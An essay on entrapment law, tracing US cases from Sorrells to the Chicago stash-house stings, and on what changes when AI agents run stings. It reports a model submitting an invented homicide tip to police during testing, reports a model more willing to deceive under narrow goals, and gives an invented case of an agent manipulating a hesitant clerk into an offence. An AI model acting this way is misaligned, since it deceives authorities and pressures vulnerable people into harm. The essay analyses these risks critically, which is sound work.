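# When AI agents sent to detect wrongdoing cause it

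## How an undercover conversation can cause the offence it reports

A sting operation is an investigation that creates an opportunity to commit an offence and records who takes it. For example, an officer poses as a drug buyer and colleagues arrest the person who sells. The officer's invented identity is called a persona. A persona that poses as a possible victim, customer or accomplice so that offenders reveal themselves is called a decoy. Police often use stings against offences that nobody reports, such as drug sales, which both buyer and seller want to keep secret. An old danger of stings is that an investigator who asks often enough, or offers enough, can bring about an offence that the suspect would never otherwise have committed. Under the doctrine of entrapment, a case fails, or a judge stops it, because the state brought about the offence.

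Some police forces, charities and researchers have begun to use conversational agents in undercover roles. A conversational agent is an AI system that holds a conversation in text or speech and chooses its own replies. It needs some skill at persuasion to keep a wary stranger talking, and with the same skill it can talk a person into the offence it is there to detect.

### A hesitant seller

In an invented case, Daniel processes claims at a health insurer. He writes on a forum where some members trade leaked files that his employer's customer database is so poorly secured that any clerk could copy it. Investigators who watch the forum run a conversational agent, which messages him privately as "Marta", a broker who buys customer records, and asks whether he has any for sale. Daniel answers that he was only complaining about the security and isn't selling anything.

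The agent persists, asking as if out of curiosity what a file like that would contain. Daniel says names, addresses and policy numbers. He adds that the company has cut his hours and that he is behind with the rent. In its next message, the agent offers him 4,000 dollars and points out that this would cover the arrears. Daniel replies that he could lose his job, and that it wouldn't be right anyway. The agent says that the records go to a marketing firm, that nobody gets hurt, and that the insurer hardly deserves his loyalty after cutting his hours. Daniel stops answering.

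Four days later the agent writes to Daniel again, says that Marta was once in the same position, and raises the offer to 9,000. It tells him that fifty rows, rather than the whole database, will show her client he is genuine, but that the client decides tonight. Daniel sends fifty rows at twenty to midnight. The agent reports that an employee of the insurer has supplied customer records to an undercover buyer. It attaches the file, the time of the transfer and the account he named for the payment.

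Every statement in that report is true, but it leaves out how the conversation changed. The first message gave Daniel an ordinary opportunity to sell. He had talked in public about access to something that people on the forum buy, and a genuine broker would have written much the same message. If he had named a price, the agent would have found a seller. The question about the file's contents is borderline because it gathers information but also continues a conversation that he had closed.

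The agent's conduct becomes inducement when it ties the money to the rent, a need the man had confided. Inducement is conduct by an investigator that goes beyond offering an ordinary opportunity and pushes a person towards the offence. When he raises a moral objection, the agent gives him an excuse. After he goes silent, it returns with more than double the price and a much smaller first step, and it sets a deadline that leaves him no time to reconsider.

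The investigators can fairly reply that real brokers also haggle, flatter and come back, and that an experienced seller may well turn a stranger down at first because the stranger could be a police officer. A decoy that withdrew at the first refusal would catch mainly careless sellers. Daniel's "I'm not selling" could mean either that he doesn't do such things or that he doesn't trust Marta yet.

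Which of these Daniel meant depends on his predisposition, his readiness to commit the offence before the investigator approached him. The transcript gives only hints about this. He never haggles or tries to find out who Marta is, and his objections concern his job and his conscience. The agent has also changed that readiness, because Daniel is more willing to sell after four days of talking to Marta than he was before.

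### Three errors, one of them hard to see

An undercover agent can miss an offender, as when a man who sells customer records every month finds Marta's manner suspicious and blocks her. It can also make a false report of an offence or a sighting that never took place. Or it can report a manufactured offence, one that would not have happened without the investigator's conduct. Fixing one of these errors can worsen another or leave it unchanged. An agent that presses harder will probably miss fewer offenders but manufacture more offences. Requiring every report to include the full log and the files guards against false reports but does not, on its own, prevent manufactured offences.

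At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, a language model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. Nobody had asked the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to look into crime. Its developer, the AI company Anthropic, had it "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), and one of those pages had a form for tips about the homicide. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page.

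Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that the site gave no description of the perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators, and that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

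Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incident with cases that had "minimal real-world impact". Bot Mutiny also quotes the company's view that the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible given the task. If so, a police department can receive an invented witness statement from a model that had no intent to mislead. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit filling in forms.

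Still, a detective could have dismissed this tip in a few minutes. He would have looked for the description the witness meant and found none on the page, then looked for the witness and found a blank field. Checks like these would not expose a manufactured offence. Daniel and the fifty rows exist, the insurer's access log shows the export, and he may well confess. Further investigation only strengthens the case, because all of this evidence bears on whether he did it, and he did. No log records the fact that matters, which is what he would have done if the agent had stopped at his first refusal.

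To judge whether Marta caused Daniel's offence, we can ask whether he would have sold the records if he had met only ordinary opportunities, such as a real broker or Marta's first plain offer. Every successful sting causes its offence in the trivial sense that Daniel could not have sold records to Marta if she had not been there. Nobody can observe what a single man would have done otherwise, but we can estimate the share of caused offences in a large group by comparing people whom an agent pressed with similar people who received one plain offer.

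Court records are a poor substitute for such a comparison. For *Rethinking Entrapment*, Colquitt (2004) searched the US appellate decisions of 2002 for the word "entrapment" and found 435 opinions. Of these, 138 actually involved the defence, and it succeeded in seven. Colquitt, a law professor and retired judge, thinks the defence is failing, though he concedes that the count is too limited to prove it. The low number could also mean that the police rarely entrap anyone, and his reasons for distrusting it are good on either reading.

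Many cases never reach an appeal, because prosecutors may bring no charge, the defendant may take a plea, or a jury may acquit without saying why. Other cases reach an appeal but leave no record of entrapment. Lawyers often have reason not to raise the defence, since it in effect requires the defendant to admit the act, which undermines his other defences. They may also raise it at trial and drop it later, or the appeal court may decide on some other ground. Some operations don't need a conviction, because the police may be content with a warning or with seizing property, and Colquitt argues that the prospect of losing in court does little to restrain them.

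### The defendant's readiness and the state's conduct

American courts use two tests of entrapment, and both come from one Prohibition case, *Sorrells v. United States* (1932). As Colquitt recounts it, a Prohibition agent visited Sorrells at home, learned that he was a First World War veteran, and claimed to be one too. Over about an hour, the agent asked him for half a gallon of whiskey as many as five times. Sorrells said he did not "fool with whiskey", but the agent kept asking, and eventually Sorrells got half a gallon and sold it to him. At the trial, the prosecution presented evidence that Sorrells had a reputation as a rum runner.

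The moves are Marta's, ninety years early: a claimed bond, and a request that returns after each refusal.

The majority of the Supreme Court held that the entrapment doctrine exists to protect otherwise innocent people whom officers induce to commit a crime. Officers may use decoys to give an opportunity to someone who is already willing, but not to draw in law-abiding people. This is the subjective test, which depends on whether the defendant was predisposed to commit this sort of offence before the state approached him.

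Justice Roberts wrote in a separate opinion that a court has to protect the "purity of its own temple", and that a defendant's bad reputation does not make official misconduct harmless. His opinion is the source of the objective test, under which a court considers whether the officers went too far in bringing the crime about. A common way to judge this is to consider how the same conduct would have affected a hypothetical person who normally obeys the law.

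Most US jurisdictions use the subjective test, and a minority use the objective one. Under the subjective test, Daniel's trial would focus on his past, and the prosecutor would look for earlier sales and try to use the forum post against him. Under the objective test, the court would focus on the agent's messages, and Daniel's past would matter little.

The two tests can also give opposite answers. Suppose the agent had sent the same messages to the man who sells records every month. He was already willing to sell them, so there was no entrapment under the subjective test, but a court applying the objective test might let him go to discipline the investigators. Now suppose a lonely or confused person gives in to pressure so mild that most people would resist it. The state's conduct may be acceptable under the objective test, and the fact that this person would never have committed the offence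 on his own matters only under the subjective test.

The police tend to dislike the objective test, according to Colquitt, because it limits their methods, and civil rights defenders dislike the subjective test because it admits evidence about a defendant's character that the rules of evidence normally exclude. Some states use both. Florida's courts moved from a subjective to an objective test, the legislature then imposed a subjective one by statute, and the state's supreme court kept a separate review of police conduct under the Florida constitution. New Jersey has a similar combination of tests.

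Both tests are indirect ways to judge whether the conversation caused the offence. The subjective test concerns one man and relies mainly on his past. The objective test concerns what a certain kind of pressure does to people in general, which is closer to something an experiment can measure.

### What changes when the undercover party is an AI agent

Long, insistent stings are not new. From December 2001 to August 2003, US federal agents ran one against Hemant Lakhani, a British clothing merchant they believed was an arms dealer. A cooperating witness, posing as the representative of a Somali terrorist cell looking for missiles, had more than 150 conversations with him. Lakhani was arrested after he bought what he thought was a working anti-aircraft missile from undercover Russian officers. His lawyer planned to argue entrapment, and the case was still pending when Colquitt wrote about it.

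All that effort went into one man, whereas a conversational agent could hold 150 conversations in an afternoon, each with a different person. The expense of talking to people has always been one reason for investigators to choose their targets carefully. If a conversation leads only one innocent person in several hundred to offend, a small operation may never encounter such a person, but a very large one will keep creating offenders and reporting them. Two open questions are how strongly a conversation influences people who had no thought of offending, and whether operators still insist on prior grounds for suspicion when conversations cost almost nothing.

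Sorrells held out for about an hour, but software can repeat a request just as pleasantly for months without taking up an officer's time. A cap on the length of conversations would help a good deal if people yield a little more with each request, but very little if most of the effect of repetition comes early or there is no effect.

An agent also replies within seconds at any hour, so a person in Daniel's position has less time to cool down, and a supervisor may not see the transcript until everything is over. In the Philadelphia case, the model submitted the tip on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. Apparently nobody was watching for false tips in that test, and police would probably supervise an operation more closely. But nobody has yet shown that anyone can step in before the offence.

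An undercover agent can also tailor its appeal to the person. The Prohibition agent happened to learn that Sorrells was a veteran and made use of it. A language model can do this with everyone it talks to, appealing to one man's need to pay rent and another's grudge against his manager. Whether tailored messages persuade better than a good standard one should be tested rather than assumed. If they do, the objective test becomes harder to apply, because an operation with ten thousand targets would use ten thousand methods, some aimed at people who are unusually easy to persuade, instead of one method that a court could approve or condemn.

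The goal that operators give the agent may matter more than any of this. If they reward it, in training or through its instructions, for incriminating replies, then a reply from Daniel earns as much as one from a habitual seller, and a refusal earns nothing. After a refusal, the agent can only earn a reward by sending another message, so it will tend to send one even if nobody intended entrapment.

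There is some evidence that models respond to goals in this way. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (February 2026) reported on Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. When prompted to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective", the model seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants. The settings were artificial and, as far as the report shows, none was a sting, but the prompt looks a lot like what a hurried operator might write.

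An AI agent may also have advantages here. It can keep a complete transcript, which human undercover work often lacks, and its operators can tell it to make one plain offer and accept the first refusal. The list of forbidden actions in the Philadelphia instructions omitted the one that mattered, which is a reason to doubt that such a list is enough by itself. Operators could also give the agent as much credit for recording a refusal and leaving as for obtaining a file, then check in trials with volunteers whether it does leave.

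## Jacobson v. United States: twenty-six months of letters to one man

In the spring of 1987, Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer in his fifties, ordered a magazine of child pornography from a Hong Kong company that postal inspectors had invented. They had also invented several other organisations and a pen friend, and had been writing to him for more than two years. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), its last major ruling on entrapment, the Supreme Court had to decide whether he had been ready to place such an order before the first letter reached him. Nobody had threatened or met him. All contact was in writing, so the case is a close precedent for an undercover chat with a conversational agent.

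### Sorrells, Sherman and Russell

Chief Justice Hughes based the entrapment defence in *Sorrells* on Congress's intent. He could not believe that Congress had meant the Prohibition statute to punish people whom officers had lured into selling whiskey. The agent who approached Sorrells as a fellow veteran had served in his division. A friend who was present testified that he believed "one former war buddy would get liquor for another". An agent can evidently induce someone with a true story as well as a false one.

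In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informer named Kalchinian met Sherman at a doctor's office, where both men were apparently being treated for drug addiction. Kalchinian said his treatment wasn't working and asked for a source of narcotics. Sherman refused, then evaded the question, then hesitated, and eventually bought drugs and shared them at cost. Prosecutors pointed to his two drug convictions, from nine and five years earlier. The Supreme Court ruled that these did not prove he was ready to sell when Kalchinian approached him, particularly as he seemed to be trying to give up drugs.

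The prosecutors also explained Sherman's reluctance as the natural caution of a dealer, and Marta's operators would say the same about Daniel's first refusal. The Court wanted other evidence that Sherman was a dealer, and there was none. Agents had found no narcotics in his apartment, and he had made no clear profit.

The federal agent in charge admitted that he had never asked how Kalchinian made contact with Sherman. Kalchinian was unpaid, but he was facing drug charges of his own and had a strong reason to give the government someone to prosecute. The Court held that the government could not use him and then plead ignorance of his methods. A police force that runs a vendor's conversational agent without reading its opening messages presumably could not plead ignorance either.

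In *United States v. Russell* (1973), the defendant was plainly ready to commit the crime. An undercover agent visited three men who were making methamphetamine, and two days later he brought them a scarce ingredient and watched them use it. The men admitted making the drug both before and after that batch. Russell, one of the three, conceded that a jury could find him predisposed, and Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, held that this defeated his entrapment claim, however useful the agent's help had been. Rehnquist allowed that police conduct might some day be so outrageous that due process would bar a prosecution, but he refused to give judges a general veto over methods they disliked.

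### The letters

In February 1984, Jacobson ordered two magazines and a brochure from an adult bookstore in San Diego. The magazines contained photographs of nude teenage boys, and the brochure listed similar shops. Federal law allowed the purchase. He later testified that he had not known the models would be so young, and the prosecution did not challenge this testimony. *Undercover Investigations and the Entrapment Defense* (Kukura, 1993) recounts that Congress banned such material from the mail later that year. Meanwhile, investigators had searched the bookstore and seized its mailing list, which included Jacobson's name.

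Judge Gerald Heaney of the federal appeals court described each of the later mailings in his dissent from the opinion by Fagg (1990) in *United States of America, Appellee, v. Keith M. Jacobson, Appellant*. The first, in January 1985, came from the "American Hedonist Society", supposedly a private club for people who lived for pleasure. Jacobson paid the membership fee and filled in a questionnaire about his sexual attitudes. He indicated an interest in material about preteen sex, but also wrote that he opposed paedophilia. He ordered none of the sexually explicit material advertised in the society's newsletters.

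The inspectors tried again in May 1986, posing as a survey firm called "Midlands Data Research". Jacobson did not complete the survey, but he asked for more information and said he was interested in teenage sexuality. Writing as the "Heartland Institute for a New Tomorrow", which claimed to lobby for sexual freedom, they then urged him to reconsider, and he completed the institute's questionnaire. They sent him a list of people who supposedly shared his interests and wanted to hear from him. According to the Justice Department's *Brief For The United States In Opposition*, every name on the list was a pseudonym for one postal inspector, Calvin Comfort.

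Jacobson did not write to anyone on the list, so Comfort wrote to him as "Carl Long". He used a technique called mirroring, in which the investigator claims to share the interests he thinks the suspect has. Jacobson replied twice and said he preferred men in their late teens and early twenties. He did not answer the third letter.

The first offer of illegal material came in March 1987, twenty-six months after the first letter, in a brochure from the US Customs Service, which was posing as a dealer in Quebec. Jacobson ordered a set of photographs, which Customs never sent. The invented Hong Kong company also wrote to him, deploring censorship and promising a way to get material to him past the "prying eyes of U.S. Customs". He asked for the catalogue and chose a magazine whose description made clear that it showed the sexual abuse of boys.

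The inspectors delivered it on 16 June 1987, arrested him and searched his home. They found the two magazines from 1984 and the material the government had sent him, but nothing else of the kind. A jury rejected his entrapment defence, and the judge sentenced him to two years' probation and 250 hours of community service.

Fagg counted two surveys, seven letters and two catalogues, and eight responses in which Jacobson showed interest. Heaney counted at least twelve solicitations. Under the Postal Service's own policy, Jacobson might not have received any of them. An inspector testified that the policy limited stings to people whose names turned up independently on at least two lists, such as the seized records of two different dealers, and Comfort acknowledged that Jacobson's name was on only one.

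The wider operation did find dangerous people. The Postal Service counted 147 convictions from it, including 35 with evidence that the offender had produced such material or molested children.

### The majority's argument

Justice White wrote for the five justices who reversed the conviction. The government did not dispute that its agents had induced Jacobson to order. As Kukura explains, the only remaining issue was therefore whether prosecutors had proved beyond a reasonable doubt that he was predisposed to commit this crime before the agents first approached him.

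The prosecution's only evidence from before January 1985 was Jacobson's purchase of the two magazines. White gave it little weight because the purchase was legal. Someone who buys something legally may well stop once it becomes a crime, since "most people obey the law even when they disapprove of it". Jacobson's tastes probably did not change after the ban, but a legal purchase could not show whether he would break the law to satisfy them.

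White then turned to the replies Jacobson sent during the investigation, which revealed sexual interests and a willingness to support groups that lobbied against censorship. White treated them as signs of a general inclination towards a range of conduct, only some of which was criminal. A person can have such an inclination all his life and never act on it illegally. The word "predisposition" may confuse people about this. The District of Massachusetts' *5.06 Entrapment*, a model jury instruction, deliberately avoids the word because it had troubled some jurors.

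The remaining evidence, Jacobson's two orders, did show a readiness to break the law. But by the time he placed them, agents had spent over two years telling him that the restrictions were illegitimate and that he had, or ought to have, a right to read what he liked. In White's view, the agents had excited his interest and also pressed him to order as part of a fight against censorship. The prosecution therefore could not prove that his readiness was independent of the agents' letters.

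The majority could rule for Jacobson without finding that the letters had changed him, because the government could not prove they hadn't. The inspectors created this problem by not making him a plain offer in January 1985, which would have produced far better evidence whether he accepted or refused.

Soon after *Jacobson*, an appeals court found no inducement in *United States v. LaChapelle*. The government had again invented a foreign company, which advertised "extremely hard to obtain erotica", but LaChapelle himself asked whether it had child pornography and ordered some at the first opportunity.

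The inspectors had a reason to send questionnaires first. An illegal offer to everyone on a mailing list would have reached people with no interest in it, and a few questions could have ruled some of them out. But the mailings that asked the questions also contained encouragement. An AI agent that gets to know a suspect before making an offer would have the same problem.

### Justice O'Connor's dissent

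Justice O'Connor counted only the government's offers to sell Jacobson child pornography. She found two, and he accepted both and asked each time for chances to buy more. He wrote to one seller that he wanted to be discreet "in order to protect you and me". No agent had appealed to his friendship or sympathy, as had happened with Sorrells and Sherman, and he could have thrown the letters away. The letters about censorship called for changes in the law and did not suggest breaking it.

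O'Connor's main legal objection was to the date by which a suspect had to be predisposed. Courts had generally asked whether he was predisposed before the government induced the crime. White moved the date back to the government's first contact with him, so even a questionnaire that proposed nothing illegal might count as the source of a later crime. O'Connor expected every defendant to take advantage of this. A bribe-taker would blame the agent's description of the money, and a drug buyer would say that talk of the drug's purity had made him want to try it.

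She also worried that investigators and lower courts might misread the rule. If the prosecution must prove that a defendant was ready to commit the crime before the first contact, the police may conclude that they need evidence of that readiness before they contact anyone. This would amount to requiring reasonable suspicion, meaning specific, checkable grounds for linking a person or place to an offence. The Court had never required that for undercover work, and O'Connor did not think the entrapment defence should introduce it.

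O'Connor also saw no reason why predisposition should include a willingness to break the law, since the statute did not require a buyer to know that he was breaking it. Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Kennedy joined this part of her dissent, but Justice Scalia joined only the rest. The jury had heard Jacobson say that he ordered to see "what all the trouble and hysteria was about". O'Connor thought it was the jury's job to decide what he meant, and it had done so under proper instructions.

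The two orders are strong evidence, and the note about discretion counts against the view that Jacobson was protesting censorship. But they date from 1987 and are little evidence of what he was like in 1985, when he received the first questionnaire. O'Connor's answer depends on treating everything before March 1987 as harmless preliminaries. That is hard to accept, because investigators wrote the letters to draw him out, one of them as an invented person whose personality they had matched to his.

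### Suspicion before the first letter

O'Connor's fear about reasonable suspicion was plausible, because the lower courts had disagreed about whether it was required. Writing for a panel of three appeals judges in *United States v. M Jacobson*, Heaney (1990) had overturned the conviction on the ground that the government needed reasonable suspicion before targeting Jacobson. Heaney argued that if Jacobson's later replies could justify the operation, agents could target whole groups of people without specific grounds, hoping that somebody would give in after enough opportunities.

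Fagg, who had dissented from that ruling, then wrote the full appeals court's opinion reinstating the conviction. He reasoned that nobody has a constitutional right to be free of investigation, and that Jacobson could have ignored the mailings far more easily than a person standing in front of him. The Justice Department made the same argument to the Supreme Court and described the operation as "a few letters, surveys, and catalogs".

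The Supreme Court reversed on entrapment alone. *Jacobson* therefore settles what federal prosecutors must prove at trial once there is inducement, but leaves open the dispute over whom the police may write to. They can still approach a person without any suspicion, at the risk of being unable to prove his predisposition later. Evidence from the investigation itself is still admissible to prove it. Kukura, who taught law to federal agents, advised them to document the first contacts with particular care, since these usually give the most convincing evidence of predisposition.

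Kukura also thought that agencies had little incentive to spend limited resources on frivolous undercover investigations. Cheap conversational agents weaken that assumption and make Heaney's fear about whole groups more realistic.

The doctrine may also not apply to some of the people who now run decoys. It limits the government and those who work for it, as Kalchinian did. In *Russell*, Rehnquist acknowledged critics' complaint that the law treats a defendant differently if the tempter was a private individual. If a charity with no link to the police did what the postal inspectors did, the defendant would probably have no entrapment defence in a federal court.

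### The same correspondence in two days

Suppose a police force has a conversational agent conduct this correspondence. On Friday evening the agent poses as a campaign group and sends a questionnaire to a man on an old customer list. On Saturday it writes as a pen friend whose tastes match his answers. On Sunday night it poses as a dealer and offers him something illegal, and he orders it. He has received about a dozen messages, as Jacobson did, but the agent has adapted each new one to his last reply.

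Much of White's argument applies unchanged. The prosecution must prove that the man was ready before Friday's first message, and neither an old lawful purchase nor an answer to a questionnaire proves it. The order is harder to interpret. Jacobson ordered only after so much effort by the inspectors that he may well have needed persuading. A prosecutor would say the second man ordered within two days of first hearing from anybody, and courts treat a quick response as a sign of predisposition. He therefore looks eager, and Jacobson reluctant, because software sent him in a weekend the same dozen messages that inspectors would have spread over twenty-six months.

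Courts have not simply gone by the calendar, however:

| Case | Length of contact | Result | What weighed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sorrells* (1932) | 60 to 90 minutes | A jury should have considered entrapment | Repeated requests, shared war service, no proof of earlier sales |
| *Russell* (1973) | Two days before the joint batch | No entrapment | The men were already making the drug |
| First Circuit case (2017) | Three requests in about ten days | No improper inducement | The agents repeated an offer without excessive pressure |
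| *Sherman* (1958) | Late August to November 1951 | Entrapment | Appeals to sympathy, aimed at a man in treatment |
| *Young* (1992) | Four months | No inducement | Friendly contact without harassment or coercion |
| *Jacobson* (1992) | 26 months to the first offer | Entrapment | No proof of readiness independent of the letters |

In *Young*, one of the cases Kukura describes, a female informant befriended a man who hoped for a romance, and she phoned him at least five times before he agreed to find a buyer for some marijuana. The court did not think he would have felt compelled to agree. In the ten-day case, the defendant was short of money and expecting a second child, but the First Circuit held that financial distress alone does not make repeated offers improper. That holding would hurt Daniel's defence, although Marta did more than repeat an offer.

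AI agents differ from the investigators in these cases more in their constant adaptation than in their speed. Comfort mirrored Jacobson by hand, over several letters. An agent can mirror a suspect in every message, and the better it does this, the less the transcript reveals about him. If the agent poses as a pen friend whose opinions are drawn from the suspect's own answers, and he agrees with them, a court learns little about what he would have said to an ordinary dealer.

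A fast campaign could be more or less persuasive than a slow one. The target has less time to cool down, but he can also easily block a stranger online. A slow campaign gives a person time to get used to an idea, and several organisations writing over two years may seem to represent public opinion. Whether a fast, adaptive conversation persuades people as much is a question for experiments, which later sections discuss.

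By the majority's logic, contact over a short period should count the same as contact over a long one, because the rule depends on the order of events, not how long they took. A court could then ignore the dates and consider how often the agent came back after silence or a refusal, and who first mentioned the crime. Jacobson left a survey incomplete, a list of pen friends unused and a letter unanswered, and each time the inspectors returned under another name. LaChapelle, by contrast, raised the subject himself. But White did not have to separate the effect of the twenty-six months from that of the letters' content, and a judge who thinks the length was decisive can also find support in his opinion.

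## Stash-house robberies and the Newburgh plot

The postal inspectors who wrote to Keith Jacobson were presumably paid the same whether or not he ordered anything. Many American stings rely instead on informants, civilians who work for investigators in return for money or leniency. Informants proposed armed robbery in Chicago and terrorism in Newburgh, New York, to men who were short of money. Details the investigators had made up then helped determine the length of the men's prison sentences.

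### The script

From 2006 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces US federal gun laws, staged robberies of imaginary drug stashes in the Chicago area. Usually, an informant tells an acquaintance about a robbery worth a lot of money. If the acquaintance is interested, he meets an undercover agent posing as a drug courier with a grudge against his employers. The courier says that he collects cocaine from a stash house, a building where the gang keeps its supply, that armed men guard it, and that he learns the address only just before each pickup. He wants the target to recruit a crew and bring guns. On the day, the crew meets him at an agreed spot, he asks whether everybody is ready, and other agents arrest them.

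Each invented detail helps the prosecution. The guards give the crew a reason to bring guns, which adds a separate offence. The secret address stops the crew from checking whether the house exists. The courier says on tape how much cocaine to expect, so nobody can later claim that he planned a small theft. The absence of cocaine is no defence, because the crime of conspiracy is the agreement itself.

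In its written policy, ATF told agents to choose people whose record, reputation or own words showed a propensity for violence or armed robbery. Some of the people they caught fitted that description, at least by their own account. In a 2012 case, an informant reported that a man selling him guns had asked about good places to rob. The man brought two recruits to the courier. One recruit said on tape that robbing houses was what he did, and the other said that he had once taken a kilogram of cocaine from a dealer.

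In *United States of America v. Leslie C. Mayfield*, Judge Sykes (2014) relates Mayfield's version of events, which the government disputed in part and the appeals court had to assume was true. Mayfield had served a long sentence for an armed carjacking in 1994. After his release in 2005 he joined programmes against reoffending, though he was also charged with possessing a gun. In the spring of 2009 he found a temporary job near Chicago and made friends with a co-worker, Jeffrey Potts, who also had a criminal record and worried about money. Potts was an ATF informant. He chose Mayfield because of Mayfield's criminal record, and the agency had not heard of Mayfield until then.

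Potts first invited Mayfield to sell cocaine, and Mayfield refused. A few days later Potts offered him a share in a robbery, and he refused that too. Potts then brought up the robbery every day at work. He said he knew Mayfield was tired of working for "chump change", and he showed off a truck he claimed to have bought with $40,000 from an earlier robbery. In late June Mayfield's car was damaged in an accident, and he could not pay for the repairs. Potts gave him $180. Two days later Potts brought up the robbery again, and this time Mayfield wavered.

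The following week Potts pointed to a tattoo on Mayfield's arm from his years in the Gangster Disciples, a Chicago street gang, and mentioned that he himself still had ties to it. Mayfield knew how the gang treated people who did not repay their debts, so he took the remark as a warning, and by the end of the day he had agreed.

From then on, the recordings show Mayfield taking an energetic part in the plan. He told the courier that he had robbed stash houses before, stressed the need for surprise and recruited others. When agents arrested the four men in August, they found three guns, two bulletproof vests and a large duffel bag in the crew's van, and another revolver in the courier's car. Mayfield claimed that it was all a bluff, that Potts had coached him, and that they really planned to rob the courier, which seemed safer than attacking a guarded house. The trial judge did not let the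 jury consider entrapment. The jury convicted Mayfield, and the judge sentenced him to 322 months, almost 27 years.

### Solicitation plus something more

In 2014 the full bench of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, voted eight to two to order a new trial. Its earlier decisions had used "inducement" loosely, and some had required it to be "extraordinary". Judge Sykes, writing for the majority, replaced this with a two-part definition. The government must have solicited the crime and also done something else that creates a risk that a person who would not commit the crime if left alone will do so.

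Sykes's examples of the additional conduct were repeated attempts at persuasion, fraudulent representations, threats, coercive tactics and harassment. She also included promises of a reward beyond what the crime would normally bring, and pleas based on need, sympathy or friendship. The list is open-ended, and the conduct does not have to be dramatic. Sorrells was offered no great profit for his whiskey, and Sherman got little more than his expenses.

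If investigators only make contact, suggest the crime and offer it on the usual terms, there is no inducement and the defence fails at once. In the invented case of Daniel, the insurance clerk, Marta's first message did no more than this. Her appeal to his rent arrears and her return after his silence are both on the list of inducements. Whether 9,000 dollars was an unusual reward depends on what real brokers pay.

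The same opinion also defines predisposition. Someone is predisposed if he was ready and willing and would probably have committed the crime without the government, or if he actively wanted to and had not yet found the means. Sykes called predisposition "chiefly probabilistic, not psychological". A man may have the urge to steal all his life and still be unlikely to do it. On this reading, a jury has to estimate what would have happened without the sting, which is close to asking whether the sting caused the offence.

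Mayfield's weeks of refusal were therefore evidence in his favour. His carjacking conviction counted against him but did not settle whether he was predisposed, because it was for a different kind of robbery and he had since tried to give up crime. The court gave little weight to his enthusiasm after he agreed. If the pressure could have drawn in a man who was not predisposed, that enthusiasm reveals little about whether Mayfield was predisposed before it began.

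Judge Easterbrook, dissenting, thought the script protected the innocent. He reasoned that no ordinarily law-abiding person would join a plan that might involve killing three armed guards, so anyone who accepted must already have been inclined to violence. This is a good argument when the target accepts a frightening first offer, but Mayfield turned that offer down. The argument is much weaker for his later acceptance, because the informant had pressed him for weeks and hinted that a gang might come for its money, so refusing looked dangerous too.

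Sykes measured predisposition at the moment when the government first proposed the crime, whereas the majority in *Jacobson* had measured it at the first contact. The difference hardly mattered for Mayfield, because Potts raised cocaine dealing when he first approached him. It would matter for a conversational agent that chats with someone for a month before suggesting anything illegal.

### A dentist, a farmer and a bank in Grenada

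Mayfield at least knew how to find guns and accomplices, but the defendants in the Seventh Circuit's *U.S. v. Hollingsworth* (1994) could hardly have committed their crime without the government. Pickard, an Arkansas orthodontist with a record of failed businesses, and Hollingsworth, a farmer, had decided to become international financiers. When they advertised a bank in Grenada for sale, a government agent answered, and they ended up laundering money for him. Preis's *Witch Doctors and Battleship Stalkers* recounts that the court considered them foolish men with "no prayer of becoming money launderers without the government's aid". They had no underworld contacts and no access to foreign banks.

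Chief Judge Posner tested the government's position with a hypothetical. Agents ask a man whether he would like to make money as a counterfeiter. He says yes, but that he knows nothing about it. They buy him a printer, paper and ink and hire his staff, so that he only has to press a button. The government's lawyer conceded that this man would have a strong entrapment defense, even though nobody had threatened him or offered him an overwhelming reward.

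The court concluded, by six votes to five, that willingness alone does not make a defendant predisposed. His training, job or acquaintances must also make it likely that a real criminal would have drawn him into the crime if the government had not. The court added that a defendant who has planned the crime and lacks only the means can still be predisposed if someone else might well have supplied them.

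Other courts have been wary of the *Hollingsworth* test. The law professor McAdams notes that a panel of the Fifth Circuit followed it, but the full court vacated the decision on a procedural ground. The Ninth Circuit rejected the test, as did the Second Circuit, which covers New York. One objection came from Abscam, the FBI operation that offered bribes to members of Congress. The members' position gave them something to sell but did not show whether they had ever thought of selling it.

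That objection shows that a person's position is incomplete evidence about him, but it leaves open the Seventh Circuit's question of how often real criminals make the offer that the sting makes. On a forum where brokers approach insurance clerks every week, a clerk who gets a decoy's message would probably have received a real one anyway. Nobody showed that real money launderers answer advertisements for Grenadian banks. If they don't, even a willing seller would probably have stayed out of crime.

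### Who heard about the robbery

Prosecutors charged 94 people in Chicago's stash-house cases between 2006 and 2013. Of these, 78.7 per cent were black, 9.6 per cent Hispanic and 11.7 per cent white, in a district whose adult population was about 18 per cent black, 11 per cent Hispanic and 63 per cent white. Defendants in several pending cases argued that ATF had chosen them by race and asked the courts to dismiss the charges.

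Their expert was Jeffrey Fagan, a professor of law and epidemiology at Columbia University. Population figures alone prove little, since ATF was supposed to be looking for violent offenders, so Fagan used state police records to build a comparison group. It contained about 290,000 people in eight counties who had been convicted at least once since 2000 of offences such as robbery, aggravated assault, drug dealing or illegal possession of a gun. About 55 per cent were black, 17 per cent Hispanic and 27 per cent white. He then used regression and two methods of matching and weighting to compare defendants with people who had similar criminal histories. Race still predicted who became a defendant. Fagan put the probability of drawing such a group of defendants by chance at under 0.1 per cent.

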